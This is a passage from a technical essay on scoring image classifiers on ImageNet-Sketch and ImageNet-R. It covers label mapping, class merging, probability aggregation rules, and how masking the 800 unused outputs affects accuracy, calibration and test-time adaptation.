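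The largest merged class is "dog", which according to the description combines 121 breeds. The ImageNet contest organisers count 120. ImageNet-1K has 118 domestic breeds plus the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog, so the count of 120 probably leaves out one of these three wild dogs.

### Is there a ceiling of 69%?

The merged classes give a rough idea of how well anyone could do on a sketch test with 1,000 classes. Suppose the merging is exactly right, so that a drawing reveals its merged class but nothing about which original class it came from. If a merged class unites $k$ original classes with $m$ drawings each, the best a classifier can do is guess, and it will get about one in $k$ right. That is $m$ drawings per merged class, however many originals it contains. With 690 merged classes, and assuming that they cover all 1,000 originals, the highest expected accuracy is

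$$A_{\max} = \frac{690 \times m}{1{,}000 \times m} = 69\%$$

The dog classes account for about 12 of the missing 31 points, because the correct answers across all 121 of them add up to only one class's worth of drawings.

This calculation fits human drawing habits better than it fits ImageNet-Sketch, where models have passed 69%. In 2022, Google reported a score of 77.6% for CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text. Either the drawings contain more information than the merged classes allow for, or models get some of the answers another way, such as by having seen the same drawings in training.

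The first explanation must be at least partly true. Many of the images that Google returns for "sketch of" a breed are presumably careful pencil portraits that show fur and markings. Some of the merges also go too far. African elephants have much larger ears than Indian elephants, and an artist who knows this will draw them differently. A basset hound and an Afghan hound look almost nothing alike.

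An older experiment also shows that a drawing can contain information that people don't pick up. *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015) tested a network on the TU-Berlin collection, which has 80 hand-drawn sketches for each of 250 categories. Four of the categories are "seagull", "pigeon", "flying bird" and "standing bird". People got 24.8% of the sketches in these four categories right, and the network got 42.5%. Someone who recognised a bird and then picked one of the four names at random would be expected to get 25%.

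The network had trained on other sketches from the collection, so it may have learned how the contributors used the labels. A drawing of a pigeon can also fit the label "standing bird", and recognising the bird isn't enough to tell which label the person who drew it had in mind.

### How well people do

Nobody seems to have measured human accuracy on ImageNet-R, or on ImageNet-Sketch with all 1,000 classes. In the closest experiment, reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), people sorted ImageNet-Sketch drawings into 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and airplane. This is much easier than choosing among all 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that most people can easily tell a dog from a boat but don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds.

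Seven people each did 800 trials, for 5,600 in total. They sat in a darkened room and saw each drawing for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited how long the brain could process the image. They then clicked on one of 16 categories. Each category came up equally often, so random clicking would have been right 6.25% of the time. Everyone had practised on 320 ordinary images and could earn a bonus for good performance.

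The resulting accuracy on sketches appears only as points in a plot, though the data for individual images are public. Geirhos and colleagues list sketches among the five of their 17 test sets on which people were more robust than the models. They compared people with 52 models available in 2021, so the result may not hold for current ones. People might also have done better with more time. Each image was shown only briefly, which was meant to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass.

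People tended to misclassify the same sketches as one another. Most networks also shared mistakes with one another, but on different sketches from the people. Agreement between the mistakes of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the networks had failed mainly because some drawings were bad or ambiguous, people should have failed on those drawings too. So for labels as broad as "dog" or "chair", most of the networks' mistakes probably came from the networks rather than the drawings. A few models with far more training data, including CLIP, made mistakes more like those of people.

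None of this carries over to the full list of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 16 categories cover only 227 of them, and "dog" is the correct answer for both a whippet and an Italian greyhound, so a perfect score doesn't require telling the two breeds apart.

Measuring human accuracy on 1,000 classes would be tedious but possible. For the ImageNet contest, one annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students, who had memorised the classes, were right about 90% of the time. Somebody could measure human accuracy on ImageNet-R in a few days, which would show how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

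The scoring rule also affects human accuracy. In *Game of Sketches* (2018), people typed their own guesses of what a sketch showed. Their accuracy was 67.3% when a guess had to match the label exactly, and 83.3% when the same guesses were scored under the loosest matching rule. A person who typed "duck" for a drawing labelled "drake" would be marked wrong under the exact rule and right under the loosest.

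### The case for fine labels

There are still good reasons to keep all 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K learned to separate these classes, so testing it on the same ones measures how much of that ability remains when the images are drawings instead of photographs. Nobody has to decide which classes to merge or drop, so two research groups can't get different scores by making different choices.

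Fine labels also test whether a classifier has learned more than a rough outline. To tell a Pembroke corgi from a German shepherd in a line drawing, it has to compare leg length to body length, since both breeds have upright ears and a pointed muzzle. If every breed counts as "dog", confusing the two is scored as correct, and so is a larger error such as mistaking an Afghan hound for a pug.

A scorer can also merge fine labels later, but splitting coarse labels requires going back to the images. *The Im4Sketch Dataset* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum) provides a class correspondence file, which should make it possible to score ImageNet-Sketch with both the original and the merged classes. A model that scores 60% on the original classes and 85% on the merged ones mostly recognises the kind of object but confuses close relatives. A model that scores 60% and 65% makes much more serious mistakes,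 which its 1,000-class accuracy alone would not show.

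## Matching the dataset's labels to the classifier's outputs

The scoring program needs a mapping from the classifier's outputs to classes before anyone can merge labels or compare accuracies. For example, the fifth of the 1,000 logits is for the hammerhead.

### From folder name to output number

For ImageNet-R, the procedure is:

1. Read the WordNet ID from the folder name, for example n01494475.
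2. Find that ID's position in a list of the classifier's outputs. One such list, *synset words* (2021), starts with tench, goldfish, great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead (n01494475). Programs count from zero, so the hammerhead is output 4.
3. Do the same for all 200 folders, and store the positions in ascending order of ID. The stored list starts with 1, 2, 4, 6 and ends with 988, the acorn.

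Some lists print the numbers next to the names, as OneFlow's *imagenet1000 clsidx to labels* (2021) does, which saves counting lines.

The order in step 3 matters because most loading programs never look up the ID. PyTorch's standard loader, ImageFolder, sorts the folder names alphabetically and numbers them from zero. For ImageNet-Sketch, these numbers match the classifier's outputs because the dataset has all 1,000 folders and the usual output order is also the alphabetical order of the IDs. ImageNet-R has only 200 folders, so its numbers run from 0 to 199 and don't match the outputs.

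### What happens without the conversion

Suppose a program compares the loader's numbers directly with the number of the classifier's highest output:

| Class | Loader's number | Classifier's output | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| goldfish | 0 | 1 | tench |
| great white shark | 1 | 2 | goldfish |
| hammerhead | 2 | 4 | great white shark |
| stingray | 3 | 6 | tiger shark |
| acorn | 199 | 988 | Scotch terrier |

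Without label mapping, a perfect classifier would score exactly 0% on ImageNet-R. The dataset lists its classes in the same order as the classifier's outputs but leaves out the first one, tench (output 0), so every class has a lower number in the dataset than in the outputs. A real classifier gets a few points only from mistakes that happen to match the label's number, such as taking a hammerhead for a great white shark.

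This is a common accident. In the forum thread *ImageFolder dataLoader for ImageNet with selected classes and pretrained PyTorch model*, someone had linked some of the ImageNet validation folders into a new directory and run a pretrained network on them. The program was supposed to print a message for each correct prediction, and the message was "this hardly happens!" A reply correctly blamed the loader's numbering and recommended a custom dataset that returns the original numbers. (The sample code in the reply returns class names instead, so it needs some changes before it works.)

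A mismatch between the dataset's labels and the classifier's outputs doesn't crash the program, because both numberings consist of valid integers. The main symptom is that every model, however good, has an accuracy of a fraction of a percent. Printing the predicted class names for ten images is usually enough to identify the cause. If most of the names fit the images and the program still marks them wrong, the mapping is at fault.

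A partial mismatch is harder to notice. Someone might delete the "pirate ship" folder from ImageNet-Sketch because its drawings are bad. Pirate ship is output 724, so the 724 classes before it keep their labels, but the labels of the 275 classes after it all shift down by one. A classifier that gets 40% of the drawings right in every class would then score about 29%, a believable result for sketches. Per-class accuracies would expose the mistake, since they would fall to almost zero from "pitcher" onwards.

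### Two quick tests

The first test is to score ImageNet-200, the ordinary validation photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, with the same program. ResNet-50 should get 92.1% right with the other 800 outputs masked, and somewhat less without masking. Photographs are better for this test than renditions because the expected accuracy is high enough that a score of 29% would suggest an error.

ImageNet's validation images come in one flat directory, with their labels in a separate file that numbers the classes differently from PyTorch and TensorFlow. mkolod's *ImageNet validation set fix* gives the example of the sea snake, which is 490 in ImageNet's label file but 65 in PyTorch and TensorFlow. The safest fix is to sort the images into folders named by WordNet ID and then use the same lookup as for ImageNet-R.

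The second test is to reproduce a published figure on ImageNet-R itself, such as ResNet-50's error of 63.9%. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) cites Hendrycks and colleagues for 63.8%, so a difference of 0.1 points doesn't matter. Differences in resizing and cropping could add a few more tenths. When Rusak and colleagues reran a much larger network, they matched its published ImageNet accuracy to within 0.1 points but were up to 0.6 points off on a set of corrupted photographs, and they suspected differences in preprocessing.

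A bigger difference can come from a wrong mapping, but also from unmasked outputs or different weights. The published figure is for masked outputs, so an unmasked run will give a higher error. PyTorch now offers newer ResNet-50 weights that get about 81% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, while the weights in the published comparison get 76.1%.

Both tests are worth running. The ImageNet-200 test checks the mapping under easy conditions, but a program could pass it and still read an incomplete copy of ImageNet-R.

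### How common software does it

A program can convert either the labels or the outputs. To convert the labels, it replaces the loader's label 2 with the classifier's index 4 for every hammerhead. To convert the outputs, it selects the 200 relevant logits in the stored order, which puts the hammerhead's logit at index 2 to match the loader's label.

The evaluation script that Hendrycks and colleagues released with ImageNet-R marks each of the 1,000 class IDs as in or out of ImageNet-R and keeps only the logits of those that are in. The kept logits stay in their original order.

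The timm library, a large collection of pretrained PyTorch classifiers, does the same with a stored list. A copy of its files on Hugging Face includes one text file with the ImageNet-R IDs and another with their output numbers. The user has to pass the list of numbers to timm's validation program. Leaving it out produces the near-zero accuracies described above.

Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* (2023), part of its CVNets library, converts the labels by looking up each ImageNet-R ID in the list of 1,000 and storing its position. Apple's *imagenet_r.py* (2024) does the same lookup in CoreNet, the successor library. Apple's *base_imagenet_shift_dataset.py* (2024) then replaces the label each time the program loads an image. That file also prevents the dataset from being used for training and checks that the model has at least 1,000 outputs, but it doesn't check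 their order. Some older TensorFlow models have 1,001 outputs, with an extra "background" class at the start. Such a model would pass the check, but every label would be off by one position.

In TensorFlow's copy of the dataset, the labels are already converted to integers from 0 to 999. Since version 0.2.0, each file name also includes the WordNet ID, so users can check the conversion. The Hugging Face user axiong's copy, *imagenet-r*, labels the images with WordNet IDs, so users have to look up the corresponding integers themselves.

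| Software | Label of a hammerhead | Outputs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation script | 2 | 200 |
| timm, with the list | 2 | 200 |
| Apple | 4 | 1,000 |
| TensorFlow | 4 | up to the user |

Either approach works by itself, but combining them brings the accuracy back to near zero. For example, if someone loads TensorFlow's labels and then selects the 200 logits as in the original script, a correctly recognised hammerhead has prediction 2 but label 4.

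Selecting 200 logits and replacing the labels also give different scores when both are done correctly, because the classifier can still predict one of the other 800 classes if only the labels are replaced.

### Several outputs for one category

So far, each label has matched exactly one output. That stops being true if the scorer merges classes, or accepts both "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" for a cartoon husky. It is also rarely true for datasets with their own categories. For example, *'Part'ly first among equals* (2016) tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures from PASCAL VOC, an older collection in which every breed is just "dog". (PASCAL also has cows, and ImageNet-1K has no class for them at all.)

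There are four obvious ways to turn the outputs in a category into one score:

- add up their probabilities
- average their probabilities
- average their logits
- take the highest one.

For the last rule it makes no difference whether one uses logits or probabilities, since softmax preserves the order.

The rules can each give a different answer. For example, an invented classifier has only 16 outputs: eight dog breeds, four bears, two foxes and two wolves. Given a drawing of a white, furry animal, it assigns a logit of 6 to the polar bear and 0 to each of the other bears. The Arctic fox gets 5.5 and the red fox gets 0. Each wolf gets 4.5, and each dog breed gets 4.

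| Category | Sum of probabilities | Average probability | Average logit | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 34.4% | 4.3% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| bear | 32.0% | 8.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| fox | 19.4% | 9.7% | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| wolf | 14.2% | 7.1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Winner | dog | fox | wolf | bear |

Summing the probabilities favors categories with many outputs. Here the dog category wins because it has eight breeds, although none gets more than 4.3%. Averaging the probabilities removes this advantage. Averaging the logits lowers a category's score for every member that clearly doesn't fit, so the low logit for red fox lowers the score of the category it shares with Arctic fox. That seems a poor rule for broad categories, because a clear picture of a husky should get a low logit for pug. The highest-output rule scores each category by its highest member alone.

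### Sum or average?

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) mapped ImageNet classes to the 16 everyday categories later used in the sketch experiment and summed the class probabilities within each category. By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues had switched to averaging them, which they call optimal.

The argument is about how common each class is in the test. ImageNet-1K has roughly equal numbers of training photographs per class, so a classifier's probabilities assume that all classes are equally common. In the 16-category test, the categories are equally common instead. If category $C$ contains $n_C$ classes that share its images equally, each of them makes up only $1/(16\,n_C)$ of the test. Reweighting the probabilities $p_k$ accordingly gives

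$$P(C) \propto \sum_{k \in C} \frac{p_k}{16\,n_C} \propto \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k \in C} p_k$$

which is the average. With equal numbers of images per original class, every $p_k$ has the same weight and the sum is correct. So the sum is the better choice for somebody who scores ImageNet-Sketch with the merged classes of Im4Sketch, where "dog" has about 121 times as many drawings as an unmerged class.

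Whether averaging is optimal also depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. Suppose a classifier gives 90% to "Siberian husky" and 10% to "African elephant" in a test with 118 dog breeds and two elephants. The dogs' average is 0.76% and the elephants' is 5%, so the official answer is "elephant". This follows from the assumptions, however odd it looks, because African elephants would be 59 times as common as huskies in such a test. But classifiers are often badly overconfident on unusual images, and if the 90% and 10% are inaccurate, averaging can turn a good answer into a bad one.

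Summing probabilities can favor categories that contain many ImageNet classes. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 classified most photographs with one type of heavy distortion as "dog" or "bird". These two categories have by far the most ImageNet classes, so they tend to get the highest sums when a network spreads its probability over everything. But this bias can't explain why the same network classified almost every picture with strong noise as "bottle", which has few classes. Geirhos and colleagues also found that class frequencies didn't fully explain these preferences.

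Retraining the network's last layer with 16 outputs would avoid the choice. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this in 2021 because retraining involves many choices of its own, and because the last layer of one small network, ShuffleNet, holds more than half of its parameters.

### Mapping DomainNet to ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, including paintings, clip art and sketches. They matched 164 of these classes to 463 ImageNet classes and used the simplest rule, which accepts any member of the category. For a "bird" image, the classifier is correct if its top prediction is any of the accepted birds. This is the highest-output rule applied to all 1,000 outputs.

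They first matched the class names automatically, then corrected the matches by hand. The automatic step had matched "hot dog" to "dog" and had left the orangutan out of "monkey" because its ImageNet name doesn't contain that word. To check the corrected mapping, they ran a classifier on DomainNet's ordinary photographs and looked at which categories it confused. This is a good way to find forgotten classes, but it's much less likely to reveal a category that accepts too many classes, because extra accepted answers only make the results look better.

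The published counts suggest that some categories do accept too much:

- "Dog" has 132 ImageNet classes, but ImageNet-1K has only 121 dogs, even with the three wild ones. Wolves and foxes would account for most of the rest.
- "Snake" has 28, but there are only 17 snakes. The 11 lizards in ImageNet-1K would exactly make up the difference.
- "Bird" has 39, but there are 59 birds. If the count is right, a classifier that correctly recognises a pelican in a "bird" image may get no credit.

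The accepted classes across all 164 categories add up to 511, more than 463, so some ImageNet classes must belong to more than one category. That can be reasonable. For example, DomainNet has both "cup" and "coffee cup", and "coffee mug" is a fair answer to either.

It is hard to tell how much this affects the scores. ResNet-50's error was 40.1% on DomainNet's photographs, compared with 23.9% on ImageNet-1K, even though accepting any breed of dog should make the task easier. Some of the increase may come from missing classes like the pelican, and some from differences between the two datasets' photographs or from bad labels in DomainNet. On the sketches the error was 82.0%, and no plausible fix to the bird category would change that figure much.

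## Masking the other 800 outputs

A program that matches every label to the right output can still score ImageNet-R in two ways. It can predict the class with the highest of the classifier's 1,000 logits, or it can mask the 800 classes that ImageNet-R leaves out and predict the highest-scoring of the remaining 200. Masked accuracy is always at least as high as unmasked accuracy.

### Why masking never lowers accuracy

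Call the set of 200 classes $S$, an image's label $y$, and its logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$. The unmasked and masked predictions are

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{1 \le k \le 1000} z_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y}_S = \arg\max_{k \in S} z_k$$

In code, masking means either selecting the 200 logits or setting the other 800 to minus infinity. Both give the same prediction.

Suppose the unmasked prediction is correct. Then $z_y$ is the highest of all 1,000 logits, so it is also the highest of the 200 in $S$, and the masked prediction is correct too. Masking therefore never turns a right answer into a wrong one. It turns a wrong answer into a right one when the true class beats the other 199 classes in $S$ but loses to at least one class outside it. The masking gain is exactly the share of images for which this happens:

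$$A_S - A = \text{share of images with } \max_{k \notin S} z_k > z_y = \max_{k \in S} z_k$$

where $A_S$ is the accuracy with masking and $A$ the accuracy without it. (This ignores ties, which are very rare.)

The proof requires every label to lie in $S$, as it does on ImageNet-R. Applying the same mask to the whole ImageNet-1K validation set would limit accuracy to at most 20%, because the program could never predict the other 800 classes.

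Masking can also replace one wrong answer with another. If a classifier's top prediction for a cartoon whippet is "comic book", masking that class makes the highest-scoring remaining class the prediction, which might be "Italian greyhound". A list of common confusions based on masked predictions therefore contains many classes that ranked second or third before masking.

### How a ranking can flip

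Since the gain differs between models, masking can change which of two models looks better. In this invented example, both models classify the same 1,000 renditions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without masking | 400 | 450 |
| Right only with masking | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong either way | 400 | 500 |
| Unmasked accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Masked accuracy | 60% | 50% |

Model B leads by 5 points without masking, but model A leads by 10 with it, because masking raises A's score by 15 points more than B's. A ranking flips whenever the trailing model gains more from masking than the leader does, by a margin larger than the unmasked lead.

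Model A is better at telling the 200 classes apart, but it often predicts a class outside them. These errors may be minor, such as predicting "Eskimo dog" for cartoon huskies, or serious, such as predicting "comic book" for a fifth of all renditions regardless of what they show. The two accuracies can't distinguish these cases, which only a list of the predicted outside classes would reveal.

Models in the middle of the range have the most to gain. A perfect classifier gains nothing, and a random guesser goes from 0.1% to 0.5%. In general, the gain can't exceed the masked accuracy or the unmasked error rate. Within those limits, I'd expect large gains for two types of classifier:

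- those that recognise the kind of object but mix up near neighbours, since ImageNet-R leaves many of the neighbours out
- those that react to the medium instead of the subject, and so choose classes like "comic book" or "teddy bear".

Masking does not help a classifier with only 200 outputs, because it has no others to mask. Comparing it with an unmasked 1,000-output classifier would unfairly favour the smaller one.

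The choice to mask can also affect whether a training method appears to work. Suppose a method teaches a network to stop answering "comic book" for cartoons and changes nothing else. The network's unmasked accuracy could rise a lot, while its masked accuracy would stay the same.

### Nobody seems to have published the gain

No model seems to have reliable published accuracies on ImageNet-R both with and without masking. This gap is strange, because one run of the classifier is enough to compute both.

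*ImageNet-Hard* comes closest to an independent check of the masked figure. It lists 35.4% accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, near the 36.1% from Hendrycks and colleagues. It also lists 18% for a random guesser with 36 attempts per image, which is 36 divided by 200, so the ResNet-50 score is probably masked too. However, it lists no unmasked score next to that one.

The same source reports 22.9% accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch, where all 1,000 classes are possible answers. The 12.5-point difference from ImageNet-R doesn't measure the gain from masking, because the classes and styles also differ. The six models tested, from AlexNet to CLIP, rank in the same order on both sets, which is weak evidence that the number of options doesn't change the ranking of models this far apart in accuracy. We can infer little from this about models within a few points of each other.

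Measuring the gain would be easy. The logits of 30,000 images take up about 120 megabytes, and a few lines of code can take the highest of 1,000 and the highest of 200 for each image. The result would also be precise. Because the gain is a share of images, a gain of 10 points has a standard error of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.17 \text{ percentage points}$$

Some tests use fewer than 200 classes. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) describes a classifier built from an image generator. Its ImageNet-R test covers only the classes that are also in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and uses 10 images of each. The paper selects the images by cycling through the styles in alphabetical order, so that as many styles as possible appear. The test therefore has at most 1,000 images and a different mixture of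 styles from the full set. If the classifier chooses only among the tested classes, it also has at most half the usual number of options. A score from this test isn't comparable with an ordinary ImageNet-R score, masked or not.

### From 23.9% to 7.9%

The effect of masking on photographs is just as uncertain. As mentioned earlier, ResNet-50's fall in error from 23.9% on ImageNet-1K to 7.9% on ImageNet-200 mixes the effect of different photographs with that of fewer options. Let $x$ be the error on the ImageNet-200 photographs with all 1,000 outputs active. Then the fall of 16 points splits into two parts:

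$$23.9 - 7.9 = \underbrace{(23.9 - x)}_{\text{different photographs}} + \underbrace{(x - 7.9)}_{\text{masking gain}}$$

Hendrycks and colleagues don't report $x$, and there seems to be no reliable figure elsewhere. It is at least 7.9%, because masking never raises the error, and at most 23.9% if the 200 classes are no harder than average.

The full-set error doesn't narrow this down much. The 200 classes make up a fifth of the set, so the other 800 must have an error $w$ that satisfies $23.9 = 0.2x + 0.8w$. The table shows what follows from different values of $x$:

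| Error on the 200 classes, unmasked ($x$) | Error on the other 800 ($w$) | Due to different photographs | Due to masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 27.9% | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| 12% | 26.9% | 11.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 16% | 25.9% | 7.9 points | 8.1 points |
| 20% | 24.9% | 3.9 points | 12.1 points |
| 23.9% | 23.9% | 0 points | 16.0 points |

The first and last rows of the table are hard to believe. The first would mean that ResNet-50 never misclassifies a tabby as "tiger cat" or a husky as "malamute". The last would mean that leaving out most of the terriers and snakes did not make the photographs easier to classify.

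Some of the masking gain probably comes from photographs with more than one valid label. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that about 20% of 40,000 relabelled images had more than one. If a photograph shows two objects and only the labelled one belongs to the 200 classes, the mask rules out the other, and the classifier may then get the label right.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention in the ImageNet-A paper that ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on clean ImageNet photographs of that dataset's 200 classes. Those classes are a different list from ImageNet-R's and weren't chosen for being popular with artists, so an error below 10% doesn't depend on having classes that people like to draw. But this list also avoids lookalikes, so the result doesn't separate the effect of easier photographs from that of fewer options either.

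All it would take to find $x$ is to run ResNet-50 on 10,000 photographs without the mask.

### The practice comes from ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues used masking in 2019 to build ImageNet-A. They filtered candidate photographs with two ResNet-50 classifiers. One was trained on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned on the 200 classes. The other was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and they used 200 of its 1,000 logits. The two had similar accuracy on clean photographs of the 200 classes.

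This result is a good argument for masking as a shortcut, since it suggests that a masked classifier does about as well as one trained specifically for the smaller task. There is also a theoretical reason to expect it. Applying softmax to only the 200 logits gives the same result as dividing each original probability $p_k$ by the total for the 200 classes:

$$p_k^S = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

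This is the probability of class $k$ given that the answer is in $S$. If the original probabilities are accurate, a masked classifier already gives the best possible answer to the 200-class question, and fine-tuning can't improve it. The probabilities are much less reliable on renditions, so comparing masked and fine-tuned classifiers on ImageNet-R would be more informative than the comparison on clean photographs, but no such comparison seems to exist.

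Masking also made the ImageNet-A filter stricter. The filter removed a photograph if either classifier got any of ten crops right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A classifier that gets an image wrong with the mask also gets it wrong without the mask, so the photographs that passed are hard under both scoring rules. A filter based on all 1,000 outputs would have kept photographs for which the classifier's best guess among the 200 classes was right, and anyone who applied the mask later would have scored well on them.

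For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues took the idea of a 200-class subset from ImageNet-A. The mask is in the evaluation script described earlier, but it isn't mentioned in the paper's description of the dataset, the results table, or the repository description that Ecosyste.ms preserves. A reader who works from the paper alone could easily score a new model on all 1,000 outputs, compare it with the published 36.1%, and conclude that the new model is worse than it is.

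### What happens to confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top prediction. Masking affects confidence less predictably than it affects accuracy.

Every class in $S$ keeps or increases its probability, because the formula divides it by a number no greater than 1. In the earlier example of the cartoon cat, "tabby" had 27% and "tiger cat" had 72%. Masking raises "tabby" to nearly 100%, which is an improvement if the label is right.

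Suppose a classifier gives 90% to "comic book", 6% to "whippet" and 4% to the correct answer, "Italian greyhound". With the mask, "whippet" gets 60% and "Italian greyhound" 40%. The prediction is still wrong, but the confidence has fallen from 90% to 60%. The new confidence is also strange, because it depends entirely on the ratio between two classes that together got only 10% before masking.

Masking also affects calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences. Masking can raise or lower confidence while it raises accuracy, so the calibration error can increase or decrease.

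Another common measure, the log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If the 200 classes together have a probability of $m$, masking lowers an image's log-loss by $-\ln m$. In the whippet example, where $m = 10\%$, the log-loss falls by 2.3, even though the answer is still wrong. Masking therefore never worsens the log-loss or the error rate, and it lowers the log-loss most on images where the classifier gave the outside classes the most probability.

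Masking should substantially change the probabilities from classifiers with many similar classes. Steven Basart points out in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that such classifiers spread their probability over several lookalikes, so they seem unsure about ordinary images. For example, a classifier might give an image of a husky 40% "Siberian husky", 35% "Eskimo dog" and 25% "malamute". Masking removes the last two classes and raises "Siberian husky" to 100%. That is appropriate if the image must show one of the 200 classes, but misleading if it could show a malamute.

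The nearest measurements are for ImageNet-A. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested ResNets, ensembles of ResNets, and ResNets with a small added network that estimates uncertainty. They restricted the logits to the 200 classes before the softmax. Average confidence was between 34% and 42%, and the models gave wrong answers with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images. They call these confidence levels reasonable, but accuracy was only about 10% or lower, so the models were still overconfident by more than 20 points on average. There are no unmasked figures to compare with.

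Lu and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by a constant tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a standard way to correct confidence. This generally didn't help on the shifted test sets, and in a few cases it did considerable harm. The same might be true of renditions. It is safest to measure calibration with the same outputs the classifier will have in use, and to report any mask.

### Models that adapt during the test

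When a method changes the classifier during testing, masking can affect what the classifier learns as well as how the program scores it.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a classifier to new images without using any labels. Their method makes the predictions more confident by reducing their entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

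The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. For each batch of test images, the method updates the network's normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the signals inside it.

The sum can run over 1,000 classes or over 200. In the cartoon cat example, the entropy over all 1,000 outputs is about 0.64. If one could change the logits directly, a small step to reduce the entropy would raise the logit of every class with a probability above $e^{-H}$, here about 52%, and lower the others. That raises "tiger cat" and lowers "tabby", so the adaptation makes the mistake worse. With the mask, "tabby" already has nearly all the probability, and there is little left to change. (Real methods change layers that all images share, so the effect on any one image is less direct.)

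More generally, the entropy over 1,000 outputs splits into three parts:

$$H = \underbrace{-m \ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)}_{\text{inside or outside } S} + m\,H_S + (1-m)\,H_{\text{outside}}$$

where $m$ is again the total probability of the 200 classes, and $H_S$ and $H_{\text{outside}}$ are the entropies within each group. Masking leaves only $H_S$. Without it, the classifier can reduce its entropy by moving all its probability to outside classes, which on ImageNet-R is always wrong. The mask rules this out, but it doesn't stop the method from reinforcing mistakes among the 200. If the classifier prefers "whippet" for an Italian greyhound, adaptation will probably strengthen that preference with or without the mask.

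*REALM* (2023) explicitly selects the ImageNet-R outputs before adapting. That seems the best practice if the final score is masked, though the method then learns from information about which classes can occur. A third option is to adapt on all 1,000 outputs and mask only when scoring. The three procedures can give different accuracies for the same method and classifier, so a results table needs to specify which one was used.

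Other parts of these methods also depend on the number of classes. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) adds a term that discourages a network from giving every image the same answer, by pulling the average prediction towards an equal share for each "available" class. If that meant all 1,000 classes, the target would put 80% of the predictions on classes that never occur in ImageNet-R. With only the 200 classes, the target is much more sensible, though still not quite right, because some classes have more images than others.

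*MEMO* (2021) describes a method that adapts to a single image by averaging the predictions for many distorted copies of it and reducing the entropy of the average. Its developers considered adapting only when the entropy was more than half its maximum. The maximum is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for 1,000 classes and $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ for 200, so the threshold would be about 3.5 or 2.6. (They found that the threshold made results slightly worse in validation.)

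The results for ResNet-50 give some idea of how much is at stake:

| Procedure | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.9% |
| Adjusted normalisation only | 61.1% |
| Adjusted normalisation and Tent on one image | 60.0% |
| Adjusted normalisation and MEMO | 58.8% |

The starting point is the published masked figure. The normalisation step uses statistics from inside the network, not the class outputs, so masking during adaptation could affect only the last 1.1 points of Tent's improvement and the last 2.3 points of MEMO's.

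Omitting the mask can do more harm to methods that adapt on many images. Rusak and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 56.1% by minimising entropy, and to 54.1% with a method that treats the classifier's own top predictions as labels. For the second method, the masking gain is the share of images that would start with a correct label with the mask and an incorrect one without it.

Rusak and colleagues give the chance level on ImageNet-A as 0.1%, which is correct for 1,000 outputs but not for 200. If they also scored the adapted networks on ImageNet-R over all 1,000 outputs, those networks had a harder task than the masked baseline of 63.8%, and adaptation helps by more than the 9.7 points in their table. If they masked the adapted networks' outputs too, the comparison is fair.

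### Should a scorer mask?

The best reason to mask is that many of the confusions it removes can't be resolved from the labels, as with the cartoon husky and the plush polar bear. Masking also makes the choice of 200 classes useful, since most of the trivial mistakes that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid involve a class outside the list.

It is hard to say how many confusions of this kind ImageNet-R contains. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee", "honeycomb" and "bee house". ImageNet-R's class list includes tabbies and huskies, so it probably allows more of these confusions. Even so, ambiguous labels would be unlikely to explain all of a 15- or 20-point masking gain on ImageNet-R.

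The rest would be real errors. A classifier that mistakes a drawing of a lighthouse for a radiator has made the kind of egregious error that ImageNet-R should expose. But "radiator" isn't one of the 200 classes, so the mask removes that output, and if "lighthouse" has the highest score among the remaining classes, the classifier gets full credit. Masking treats this case the same way as the husky.

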